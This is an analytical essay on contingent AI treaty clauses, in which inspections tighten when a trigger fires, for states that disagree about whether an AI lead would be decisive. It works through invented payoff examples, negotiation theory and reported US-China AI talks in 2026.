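# Contingent treaty provisions when states disagree about whether an AI lead would be decisive

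## Why states that disagree about AI want different inspections

A contingent treaty provision is a term in an international agreement that takes effect only if a stated event occurs. The case for including such terms in a treaty on artificial intelligence starts from a disagreement about how AI will develop. Some officials and researchers think AI could soon improve so quickly that a country a few months ahead of its rivals would dominate them. Others expect decades of gradual progress in which rivals copy one another, as they have with most technologies. Governments that disagree about this will also disagree about how closely to watch each other's laboratories, and their negotiators must settle that question to write an AI treaty.

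A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough that rivals can no longer resist the state that holds it or catch up with it. The United States did not have one even when it alone had nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, because the Soviet Union both resisted it and caught up. People who expect AI to provide such a lead usually expect a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far greater capability within months. They reason that AI could do AI research itself. Once AI systems can design better successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and a small head start could grow into a gap that nobody else can close. In a *slow takeoff*, the same rise takes many years. People who expect this point to steps that better software cannot speed up much, such as building chip factories and power stations or getting an army to change how it fights.

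*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes how governments might behave if they believed an AI lead could be decisive. In one scenario, the United States races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. In another, countries that fear a rival's decisive military advantage sabotage each other's AI projects, or threaten to. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, so they have a stake in the alarming view that a lead would be decisive. Even so, they list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the hard problems a US national project would face.

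### From belief to inspection

A *verification regime* is the set of declarations, monitoring and inspections that parties to a treaty use to check that everyone is keeping it. For AI, it might include lists of large data centres, meters on their power supply, and visits by foreign inspectors. How strict a regime each state wants depends heavily on how much harm it thinks one missed violation would do.

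A little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Suppose a state has signed a treaty that limits AI development, and it worries that its rival will cheat. Its expected loss from cheating that it fails to catch is

v × (1 − d) × p × L

where v is the chance that the rival cheats, d is the chance of catching the violation in time to undo it, p is the chance that an uncaught violation becomes decisive, and L is the loss if it does. If the state will put up with an expected loss of at most T, it needs

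d ≥ 1 − T / (v × p × L).

In an invented example, two states each put the chance that the other will cheat at 10%, count a decisive defeat as a loss of 1,000, and tolerate an expected loss of 1. The *fast-expecting state* sets p, the chance that a covert AI gain would soon be decisive, at 50%, so it needs a regime that catches 98% of violations. The *slow-expecting state* sets p at 2% and needs to catch only half. If it set p at 1%, it would need no inspection. The two states want very different treaties even though they distrust each other and fear defeat equally.

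This crude formula leaves out the smaller harms of cheating, which would give even the state that expects slow AI progress some reason to inspect. It also treats the chance of cheating as fixed, although a rival that expects to get caught will presumably cheat less. Accounting for this deterrence would lower both states' inspection requirements without changing which state's are stricter.

How quickly inspectors need to detect a violation depends on how fast a state expects takeoff to be. Discovering a violation a year late still leaves a state time to build up its own programme in reply if takeoff is slow, but may be useless if takeoff is fast. A state that expects a fast takeoff therefore wants inspectors who are quick as well as thorough, which probably means a permanent presence or access at short notice.

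Raising confidence from 50% to 98% makes inspection expensive, but the intrusion is a bigger burden than the money. Barnett and Scher think states can probably see a good deal of one another's AI projects now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, though they warn that this could change. Large sites are hard to hide from satellites. To be nearly sure that nothing is going on elsewhere, inspectors would have to rule out undeclared sites and gains from better software running on permitted hardware. That could mean reading code, interviewing researchers and entering military and intelligence computing centres, where governments keep many secrets unrelated to AI. Companies would also have to show inspectors their trade secrets.

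Inspection is usually mutual, so a state that expects fast AI progress would also have to admit foreign inspectors. The more decisive it thinks an AI secret could be, the less it will want them near its own. An inspector who can examine a trained model closely may be able to steal it or learn how to copy it. Barnett and Scher describe a similar conflict in their sabotage scenario, where security must be tight enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists but loose enough for rival states to see each other's progress.

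The bargain looks poor to a state that expects slow AI progress. The state would be certain to give up secrets and some control over its own territory to guard against something it does not expect to happen. It could refuse without being naive or dishonest.

### What forecasters expect

Specialists disagree about several aspects of how fast AI will advance. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI going from matching the best programmers to surpassing people at nearly everything within about a year. Barnett and Scher cite it when they say that many experts expect AI companies to build systems better than people at most cognitive tasks within the next few years.

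Other groups, including the Forecasting Research Institute, ask panels of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, such questions. Respondents to such surveys have often predicted that human-level AI is decades away.

The gap between the forecasts looks enormous, but some of it comes from definitions. A survey may ask when AI will outdo skilled people in nearly every occupation, while someone who expects rapid progress may be thinking mainly of programming and AI research. AI could master both fields years before it mastered the last few occupations, and then both forecasts would be right. Survey respondents may also underestimate the pace of progress, since AI has often passed benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected.

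A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive does not establish how fast AI would improve afterward. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2050, think that the climb beyond it would take weeks, and therefore want strict inspection by 2050, if not today. An arrival date also does not give the chance that a lead would be decisive, which is what a negotiator would most like to know. The forecasts show that informed people hold very different expectations, but not which expectation a given government holds.

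### What Washington and Beijing appear to expect

The evidence on governments is thinner, and most of it consists of remarks to reporters. The clearest American statement was President Trump's on 20 November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which cited CBS News. ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.) At face value, the remark suggests he believes an AI lead would be decisive, but he gave no date or threshold. At the same press conference he left open the sale of older-generation chips to China and said the two countries could build safeguards together. A government convinced that a few months' lead would settle the balance of power would surely hesitate to sell its rival any advanced chips.

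Other American statements are mixed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for Washington, has argued that American laboratories must keep their technological advantage. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that he also thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. An official who expects the lead to last for years has less reason to worry about a small secret gain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and calling the technology "almost completely good". Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that he and Xi Jinping both want regulations.

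The U.S. government plainly does not have one forecast for AI, especially below the president. The Commerce Department issued new limits on Chinese access to AI chips in November, but the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written them, according to Mint. Bessent had publicly faulted Commerce for failing to blacklist a company with ties to a suspected smuggler. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported.

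Chinese statements focus on human control of AI. Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This concern about operators losing control of AI systems is compatible with almost any view of whether a small lead could be decisive. China's ministries objected to the new American chip rules, but they would have reason to object on economic grounds alone.

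States may also disagree about inspections for reasons other than their forecasts. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The same article included the argument that three-way nuclear talks would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A government that reasons this way about AI could refuse inspectors because it is behind, whatever it expects of takeoff. Conditional terms based on differing forecasts would do little to resolve such a dispute.

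These statements may not reflect what the speakers believe. A leader who wants money for AI has reason to describe the race as decisive, and a government that dislikes inspection has reason to sound relaxed. None of the statements includes a probability. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the United States as the fast-expecting state and China as the slow-expecting one, or the reverse. The labels describe simplified parties to a negotiation, and each real government probably includes people with each expectation.

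### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have at least begun to talk about AI. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September, during trade consultations, the two countries held what *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called their first AI dialogue. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

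Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to make it a standing dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) printed the two governments' texts together. They match closely, except that the American text uses "SI" where the Chinese text uses "AI", and commits to the next exchange "by" rather than "in" November.

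Neither text gives either side a way to check what the other is doing. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) found it unclear what notice each side would give the other. Stan also reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but warned against letting it "drift toward global governance".

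Expectations for the US-China AI talks in November were modest. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese state-media account, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed a shared grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for other countries. Neither agenda included inspection, and the closest either came to enforcement was the Chinese account's call for deadlines for incident reports and some consequence for a side that fails to make them. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

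Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. However, VOA noted that no written statement included this, and TechRadar noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new American chip restrictions among the threats to the wider détente.

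The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session of the separate, formal exchange for the 27th. On 24 November, the commentator Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), and proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. These reports show that the session was planned, but not whether it took place or whether anyone there raised verification.

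An incident channel could be valuable after an accident, when each side needs to know that the other did not attack it. It does very little to expose a covert gain, because the government hiding the gain would have to report it. A state that expects slow AI progress might think the channel is enough for now, but one that expects fast progress would still lack what it most wants, a way to detect covert gains.

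### The parts of a contingent agreement

A *contingent agreement* is an agreement whose terms depend on a future event that the parties forecast differently. For example, a treaty might at first require states only to declare large data centres, then let inspectors into undeclared sites once AI systems do most of the research at any leading developer. The *trigger* is the event or measurement that brings the conditional term into effect, here AI systems doing most of the research. The *judge* decides whether the trigger has been met, and could be a technical panel with members from both countries. The *consequence* is what changes as a result, here the inspectors' right of entry. The *default* is what happens if the parties take no decision or cannot agree that the trigger has been met. In this treaty, it would settle whether inspectors can enter when the panel splits evenly. A state that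 doubts the trigger will ever come may accept a consequence it would refuse today, and some draft AI agreements already contain terms of this kind. The default is likely to be the hardest part to negotiate, because a state that expects the trigger soon will want inspectors to enter unless the panel forbids it, while a state that expects it late or never will want them kept out unless the panel approves.

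## How differing forecasts can make a deal possible

Contingent agreements are common in business, where two sides often want the same deal and disagree only about the future. A basketball player may expect her new club to win the title and want a champion's pay, while the owners doubt it will win anything. They can agree without persuading each other if her contract includes a bonus that is paid only if the club wins the title.

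*Jessie Jumpshot*, a 2011 MIT OpenCourseWare teaching case, gives a numerical example of this. Jessie thinks the club has a 60% chance of winning the title, while the club thinks the chance is 10%. Each dollar of a bonus paid only if the club wins is therefore worth 60 cents to her, and the club expects it to cost 10 cents. A dollar of salary costs the club a full dollar and leaves Jessie 95 cents after her agent's commission.

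In MIT's version, Jessie has another offer worth $2.1 million and the club will spend up to $3 million, so they could agree on a salary alone. If the club's limit were $2 million, no salary alone would satisfy them both, but a salary of $1 million with a title bonus of $2 million would. Jessie would value the package at $2.15 million ($950,000 from the salary and $1.2 million from the bonus), more than her other offer. The club would expect to pay $1.2 million, well below its limit.

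In general, suppose one side promises to pay the other an amount B if some event happens. If the recipient puts the chance of the event at q₁ and the payer puts it at q₂, the recipient values the promise at q₁ × B and the payer expects it to cost q₂ × B. The difference, (q₁ − q₂) × B, is a gain they can share. It disappears if they come to agree about the odds. The gain exists only in their expectations, so either Jessie or the club will regret the bonus when the season ends.

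### What the theory claims

The same trade works when two partners share a risk. Howard Raiffa's *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) describes an oil prospector, George, who is short of cash and wants a speculator, Lloyd, to join him. They agree on five possible outcomes and what each would bring in, from a loss of $70,000 on a dry hole to a gain of $200,000, but they disagree about the odds. George gives the $200,000 outcome a 10% chance, and Lloyd gives it 5%. George sees a 13% chance that they will abandon the site after a bad seismic test and lose $20,000, while Lloyd sees a 20% chance.

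They can improve on any split they start from. Suppose George takes $20,000 more of the proceeds in the best outcome and $10,000 more of the loss if they abandon the site. By his own odds, George expects to gain $2,000 and give up $1,300, a net gain of $700. By Lloyd's odds, Lloyd expects to give up $1,000 and gain $2,000, a net gain of $1,000. Both expect to be better off, even though the amount of oil at the site hasn't changed.

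Raiffa's method can also handle a disagreement about how much an outcome is worth. If George expects $30,000 from some result and Lloyd expects $50,000, they can list the two amounts as separate outcomes and each assign his own odds to them. Governments could do the same if they disagree about how much harm a rival's AI lead would do, as well as how likely it is.

Lax and Sebenius turned this into a general principle in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). Sebenius had worked on the idea in the early 1980s, partly by studying the talks over seabed mining. Negotiators usually look for common ground, but Lax and Sebenius argue that many of the gains they overlook come from their differences. Their main commercial example is the sale of a company whose owner is more optimistic about its future than the buyer. No fixed price suits both, but the buyer can pay part now and the rest only if the company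 does well. This can suit both sides because the owner expects to receive the second payment and the buyer expects not to owe it. An owner who agrees to wait for the money also gives the buyer some reason to believe the forecast.

Egypt and Israel could not agree on a border in the Sinai until the negotiators realised that Egypt cared most about sovereignty and Israel about security. A demilitarised zone under the Egyptian flag gave both what they wanted. This shows that states can benefit from their differences, but Egypt and Israel differed in their priorities, and both could be satisfied permanently. When states differ in their forecasts, at least one will eventually turn out to be wrong and may then want to get out of the deal.

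Max Bazerman and James Gillespie popularised contingent contracts in *Betting on the Future*, a 1999 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, and claimed six benefits for them. An example in the Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* illustrates most of these benefits. A builder promises to finish an extension in two months, and the homeowner doubts it. They agree on a 5% bonus if he finishes on time and a 5% penalty if he is late.

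The main benefit here is that their difference of opinion becomes the basis of the agreement. If the builder is too optimistic, the homeowner does not have to talk him out of it. The homeowner is also less exposed to information the builder has withheld, and a builder who is lying about the date will probably balk at the penalty. Bazerman and Gillespie add that contingent contracts spread risk between the parties and give each a reason to keep its promises. The builder may still know more than the homeowner and collect a bonus for a date he was always sure to meet. The Program on Negotiation credits this warning to the Harvard professor Guhan Subramanian.

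Some of these benefits would carry over to an AI treaty better than others. Governments could sign without first agreeing about takeoff, which matters because they may not agree until it happens. Using the clause to expose insincerity would be harder. A government that says a fast takeoff is very unlikely should have little objection to inspections that begin only in a fast takeoff, so a refusal might suggest that it privately expects one. But it might also refuse because it honestly worries that the trigger could fire by mistake. The arithmetic below shows how large that worry can be.

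Negotiators may fail to find a contingent deal even when it would help both sides. Kray, Lind and Thompson argue that they are most likely to construct one when they explore their options thoroughly. They expect a negotiator to explore less when concern for the relationship is out of balance with concern about accountability. Sometimes the negotiator's own interests get in the way. Jessie's agent earns commission only on salary, so the agent would earn nothing from the bonus that most helps Jessie and the club. Similarly, a diplomat might be unenthusiastic about an otherwise good clause if their ministry would have to host the inspectors.

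### From contracts to treaties

A title bonus is worth something to Jessie because a court will make the club pay it. Raiffa likewise assumes in the oil example that George and Lloyd will honour every promise and that the law will hold them to it. States have much less to rely on. This problem came up at a State Department conference whose talks were published in *International Negotiation* (Bendahmane and McDonald, 1984). Raiffa described how he taught negotiation through simple cases, such as the sale of a house to a developer under a binding contract. David Newsom, a former under secretary of state, doubted that domestic models would transfer well to diplomacy. He argued that disputes inside a country take place under shared laws and courts, while governments accept arbitration only reluctantly and their negotiators answer to officials and legislators at home.

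Newsom's warning was about conflict resolution in general, but it applies especially to conditional clauses. An ordinary arms treaty requires sacrifices from the start, so each side soon learns whether the other will make them. A conditional clause may not require its main sacrifice until years later, when a government that did not sign it is in power. The following example sets this problem aside by assuming that both states will keep their promises.

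The Program on Negotiation advises drafters to describe the future each side expects, settle what each side must do in either future, and put both sets of terms in the contract. An AI treaty drafted this way would require light inspection if takeoff is slow and intrusive inspection if it is fast.

### Two states and two fixed regimes

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the argument works and do not estimate any real cost.

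Light inspection, perhaps declarations and monitoring of known data centres, lowers each state's payoff by 2. Intrusive inspection, with access to undeclared and secret sites, lowers it by 12. Having no treaty lowers it by 6, because both states then race.

If a covert gain in AI turns out to be decisive, each state expects harm of 50 under light inspection, 35 with no treaty, and 10 under intrusive inspection, which catches most cheating in time. The expected harm is lower with no treaty than under light inspection because a state that has not held back its own programme has a better chance of matching its rival. These figures already allow for the chance that the rival does not cheat.

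The two states agree on all of this and disagree only about p, the chance that a covert gain would be decisive. The fast-expecting state puts p at 0.40 and the slow-expecting state puts it at 0.05. Each state's expected cost is p times the harm, plus the fixed cost.

| | Fast-expecting state | Slow-expecting state |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 6 + 0.40 × 35 = 20 | 6 + 0.05 × 35 = 7.75 |
| Light inspection | 2 + 0.40 × 50 = 22 | 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.5 |
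| Intrusive inspection | 12 + 0.40 × 10 = 16 | 12 + 0.05 × 10 = 12.5 |

The state that expects fast AI progress would accept intrusive inspection, but it would rather have no treaty than one with light inspection, which would make it slow down and still leave it exposed. The state that expects slow progress would accept light inspection but would reject a treaty with intrusive inspection, so neither level would be acceptable to both states if the treaty fixed it in advance.

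The deadlock arises when one state's estimate of p is below 0.24 and the other's is above about 0.27. Light inspection is better than no treaty when 2 + 50p is less than 6 + 35p, which means p is below about 0.27. Intrusive inspection is better than no treaty when 12 + 10p is less than 6 + 35p, which means p is above 0.24. Two states that both put p at 0.10 could therefore sign a treaty with light inspection, and two that both put it at 0.50 could sign one with intrusive inspection.

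Negotiators would naturally look for a compromise, and with these numbers one is barely possible. A regime 37% of the way from light to intrusive, with cost and protection both in proportion, would cost 5.7 and leave harm of 35.2. The expected costs would be 19.78 for the fast-expecting state and 7.46 for the slow-expecting state, both slightly better than no treaty. But protection may be less than proportional, because a cheating government would move its work to the sites that inspectors still could not enter. Even a small shortfall in protection would lead the fast-expecting state to reject the treaty.

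The slow-expecting state could also offer its partner a concession on something else, such as trade, in exchange for light inspection. It gains 3.25 from light inspection and the fast-expecting state loses 2, so a concession that both value at between 2 and 3.25 would leave both better off. As with the halfway regime, they would have very little gain to share.

### A clause with a perfect trigger

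Now suppose the treaty starts with light inspection and switches to intrusive inspection when a trigger fires. Suppose also that the trigger is perfect, meaning it fires if and only if a covert gain would be decisive, and does so early enough for inspectors to do their work.

If a covert gain would be decisive, each state pays 12 for intrusive inspection and suffers harm of 10, which makes 22. Otherwise it pays 2 for light inspection. The expected costs are

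fast-expecting state: 0.40 × 22 + 0.60 × 2 = 10

slow-expecting state: 0.05 × 22 + 0.95 × 2 = 3.

Both states sign, and each does better than under its favourite fixed regime, where the fast-expecting state would lose 16 and the slow-expecting state 4.5. The fast-expecting state gains because it thinks there is a 60% chance it will never have to admit the intrusive inspectors. The slow-expecting state gains because it thinks it will almost certainly bear only the burden of light inspection, yet it is protected if it is wrong.

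Unlike Jessie's bonus, the conditional clause can leave both sides better off by a single observer's forecast. An observer who put the club's chances at 35% would say that the $2 million bonus moved $700,000 in expected value from the club to Jessie and created no value. An observer who put p at 0.25 would expect each state to lose 14.5 under either fixed regime, 14.75 with no treaty, and 7 under the conditional clause. With a perfect trigger, the clause is better than no treaty at any value of p. Most of the gain comes from sending in intrusive inspectors only when they are needed, which two states that agreed about AI would also want. The states in this example cannot settle for a simpler treaty because they disagree about AI.

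So the clause is only partly a bet, and its value depends heavily on the trigger.

### When the trigger makes mistakes

A trigger can fail in two ways. A *missed alarm* occurs when a covert gain would be decisive but the trigger fires too late or not at all. A *false alarm* occurs when the trigger fires although no covert gain would be decisive. Let m be the chance of a missed alarm when a covert gain would be decisive, and a the chance of a false alarm when it would not. Each state then faces four possible losses.

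| | Trigger fires in time | Trigger does not fire in time |
|---|---|---|
| Covert gain would be decisive | 12 + 10 = 22 | 2 + 50 = 52 |
| Covert gain would not be decisive | 12 | 2 |

For simplicity, we assume that a trigger that fires too late is as bad as one that never fires, although in practice the states would also have to pay for the useless inspections.

A missed alarm therefore adds 30 to the cost and a false alarm adds 10. Weighting these by their chances gives an expected cost of

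p × (22 + 30m) + (1 − p) × (2 + 10a).

Putting in the two values of p gives

fast-expecting state: 10 + 12m + 6a

slow-expecting state: 3 + 1.5m + 9.5a.

Each state signs if this is less than its cost with no treaty, which is 20 for the fast-expecting state and 7.75 for the slow-expecting state. The two conditions are

12m + 6a < 10

1.5m + 9.5a < 4.75.

A few pairs of values show how they work.

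| Missed alarms (m) | False alarms (a) | Cost to fast-expecting state | Cost to slow-expecting state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 14.2 | 4.4 | Both sign |
| 10% | 30% | 13.0 | 6.0 | Both sign |
| 10% | 50% | 14.2 | 7.9 | Slow-expecting state refuses |
| 80% | 10% | 20.2 | 5.15 | Fast-expecting state refuses |

Both states agree that a missed alarm is three times as bad as a false alarm, but they fear different mistakes because each gives most weight to the one it thinks could actually happen. A missed alarm is possible only if a covert gain would be decisive, and a false alarm only if it would not. The slow-expecting state thinks there is just a 5% chance that a covert gain would be decisive, so it worries mostly about false alarms. It would accept a trigger that never fired, since the treaty would then amount to light inspection, but it would refuse one with a false-alarm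 rate above 50%, even if there were no missed alarms.

The fast-expecting state, by contrast, would sign regardless of the number of false alarms if the trigger never missed a real danger, because the worst outcome it could face is permanent intrusive inspection, which it prefers to no treaty. It would refuse if the trigger missed more than about 83% of real dangers, even with no false alarms.

Those limits are generous. Suppose the trigger were a lottery that brought in the intrusive inspectors 37% of the time, whatever was happening in AI. It would miss 63% of real dangers and have a false-alarm rate of 37%. The expected costs would be 19.78 and 7.46, the same as for the halfway regime, because a lottery between two regimes averages their costs. Both states would sign at those costs, although they would gain almost nothing and the trigger would carry no information about AI. Negotiators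 should want a trigger that clears the limits by a wide margin. These numbers are invented, so they can't show whether AI measurements could provide one.

The states would probably argue most about how sensitive to make the trigger. If it depends on a test of AI capability, for example, a lower passing score should produce fewer missed alarms and more false ones. From the first row of the table to the second, missed alarms fall from 30% to 10%, while false alarms rise from 10% to 30%. This change lowers the fast-expecting state's cost by 1.2 and raises the slow-expecting state's by 1.6. Both would still sign either version, so they would be bargaining over how to share the gain, but this kind of bargaining can still prevent a treaty.

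The states could agree more easily if false alarms did less harm. The treaty could require intrusive inspectors to leave after a few months if they had found nothing. If that reduced a false alarm's extra harm from 10 to 5, the slow-expecting state's condition would become 1.5m + 4.75a < 4.75. With a missed-alarm rate of 10%, it could then tolerate a false-alarm rate of almost 97%, up from about 48%. The fast-expecting state would worry that its rival might wait for the inspectors to leave, so it would want them to have the right to return.

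## When an agreement built on differing forecasts fails

In the worked example, neither state changed its forecast when it saw that the other was ready to sign, and both kept their promises once the trigger condition was met. Real governments are less predictable. A negotiator whose rival readily accepts a clause will wonder what the rival knows, and may lose interest in the deal.

### When a rival's signature is bad news

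Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that people who have already made every trade worth making gain no reason to trade again when each then learns something in private. The only reason left to trade is the hope of winning a bet, so each must treat the other's acceptance as evidence that the bet is a bad one.

In their example, with names added, Ada wins a dollar from Ben if outcome A happens, and Ben wins a dollar from Ada if outcome B happens. A clue numbered 1 to 5 bears on the result. The table gives the number of cases in 100 for each combination.

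| Clue | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |

Ada cannot tell a clue of 1 from a 2, or a 3 from a 4. Ben cannot tell a 2 from a 3, or a 4 from a 5. Suppose the clue is 3. Ada knows it is 3 or 4, and A happens in 20 of the 30 cases that remain for her. Ben knows it is 2 or 3, and B happens in 20 of the 30 that remain for him. Each sees a two-thirds chance of winning, so they will bet if they think no further.

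Suppose they do think further. Ben would refuse if the clue were 1, because A would then be very likely. So if Ada had narrowed the clue to 1 or 2, Ben's acceptance would mean it was 2, which is bad for her, so she should refuse. She should also refuse if the clue is 5. Ben can work this out, so if he had narrowed the clue to 4 or 5, he would take Ada's acceptance to mean 4, which is bad for him, and refuse. Both would therefore bet only if the clue were 3, where the odds are even. If they dislike risk at all, they won't bet.

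This reasoning requires what economists call common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other is willing, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Robert Aumann defined the idea precisely in 1976 and proved that two people who start with the same beliefs must have the same estimate of an event's probability once their estimates are common knowledge.

In AI, the problem is probably worst for the trigger, because each government knows far more than its rival about its own secret computing sites. A state that has found a way to do AI research without setting off the trigger will be eager for a conditional clause, since it expects to face only light inspection. Its rival can't see the secret site, but might reasonably conclude from this eagerness that the trigger misses more than it had thought.

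The theorem is a weaker objection to the treaty as a whole, because it assumes that the parties have already made every worthwhile bargain. Two states racing each other without a treaty have not, and both could gain from slowing down even if they agreed completely about AI. The theorem also assumes that people who simply start from different beliefs have already bet on those differences, so it does not rule out such bets.

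*Speculative Contracts* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2005) treats some employment contracts as bets of this second kind. An employer might let a worker choose between a fixed wage and a share of the profits to find out how optimistic the worker is. If the worker's optimism is just temperament, the employer learns nothing about the firm's prospects when the worker chooses the profit share, and so has no reason to withdraw the offer. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) takes the large volume of trade in financial markets as a sign that such differences in belief persist.

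The disagreement about takeoff seems to come mostly from different interpretations of shared evidence, since specialists who read the same published results still disagree. A state with an unpublished breakthrough would be an exception. But if its demand for strict inspection convinced a state expecting slow takeoff that it had private information, that second state would have more reason to accept the inspection.

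Private information also does less damage if it will come out later. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, describe a laptop maker bargaining with a chip supplier that alone knows whether its new chip will be ready. They need not settle this in advance, because the payment can depend on which chip the supplier delivers. In one solution it gets $4.5 million for the new chip and $3.5 million for the old one. An AI treaty could similarly set easier terms for a state whose declarations later prove accurate. But the model assumes that the facts become public by the time the terms apply, and a government with a covert programme will try to keep them secret.

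### A winner that will not pay

Like a sports bonus for winning a title, compensation for losing an AI race would fall due only after the outcome was known. By then one state would have a decisive advantage, so even if a court ruled for the loser, only the winner could carry out the ruling.

The earlier formula for the value of a promise, q₁ × B, therefore becomes q₁ × B × c, where c is the chance that the payer pays once the event has happened. c is close to 1 for Jessie's bonus but close to 0 for money owed by a state with a decisive advantage, so even a state certain of a fast takeoff should give up almost nothing for the promise.

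The clause should therefore provide inspection rather than money, while both states can still insist on their rights. A payment might still work if it falls due when there is no decisive winner. For example, the state that expects slow progress could admit intrusive inspectors at once, and the state that expects a fast takeoff could compensate it some years later if the takeoff had not come. With the costs in the worked example, both states would prefer this to no treaty if the compensation were between 5 and about 6.7. But the state that expects slow progress would first have to accept the inspectors it most objects to, then trust its rival to pay.

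### Acting before anyone knows where the danger lies

Inspections triggered by early signs require both states to make sacrifices before the danger is obvious. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this may be hard when nobody knows how close the danger is.

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. In the basic version, each player lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips. In another, a computerised spinning wheel set the threshold between 100 and 200 after the players had bought their chips. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

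Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it, while all 20 that did not know it suffered the loss. The groups that did not know had proposed higher targets but bought about 80 chips on average, roughly half as many as the groups that knew. In half of the groups the size of the loss was also uncertain, between €10 and €20, but this made no significant difference.

The incentives explain the collapse. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, a player in a group on course to meet it exactly would lose €15 by holding back even one. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range reduced every player's expected loss by 15 cents and paid every player another 5 cents. The chip was worth €2 to the group, but an expensive one cost its buyer €1 and returned only 20 cents to them.

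If states behaved the same way, they could disagree about how much harm a decisive AI lead would do and still cooperate. Not knowing how close such a lead is would be a bigger obstacle.

A warning helps if it is precise enough. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a ten-round game with 240 people from the University of Western Australia, in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120. The rest knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. The percentages below show the share of groups that raised at least $120.

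| What the group knew | Groups raising $120 or more |
|---|---|
| The exact target | 90% |
| A target between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| A warning that narrowed this to $84–$156 | 40% |
| A warning that narrowed this to $108–$132 | 70% |

There were only ten groups in each condition, so the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance. The narrow warning did lead groups to contribute significantly more in the second half of the game. But it placed the target within 10% of its expected value, and probably no one could estimate that precisely when a covert AI gain becomes decisive. The players also knew the odds, which governments do not. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* describes the evidence on whether not knowing the odds makes things worse as mixed.

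Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the versions at random, so the groups very probably failed because they didn't know the threshold. Governments that face the same incentives have the same reason to hold back, but the experiments can't show how often they would do so. The students were anonymous, met for one session and could not lose their own money, while governments can spend years negotiating and can punish each other through trade. Leaving the work to others is also harder with two states than with ten players. Everyone in a group accepted the same odds, so neither experiment tested an agreement between parties with different forecasts.

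### Who controls the trigger

Governments could strongly influence when an AI trigger is met, especially if it depends on what their own laboratories achieve, whereas a homeowner has little control over when a builder finishes an extension.

A state that wants inspectors in its rival's laboratories might set off the trigger on purpose. If the trigger is AI systems doing most of the research at any leading developer, the state's own companies could reorganise their work to meet that definition. Mutual inspection discourages this, because the state that sets off the trigger must admit inspectors too, but it won't deter a state that cares much more about seeing its rival's secrets than about protecting its own.

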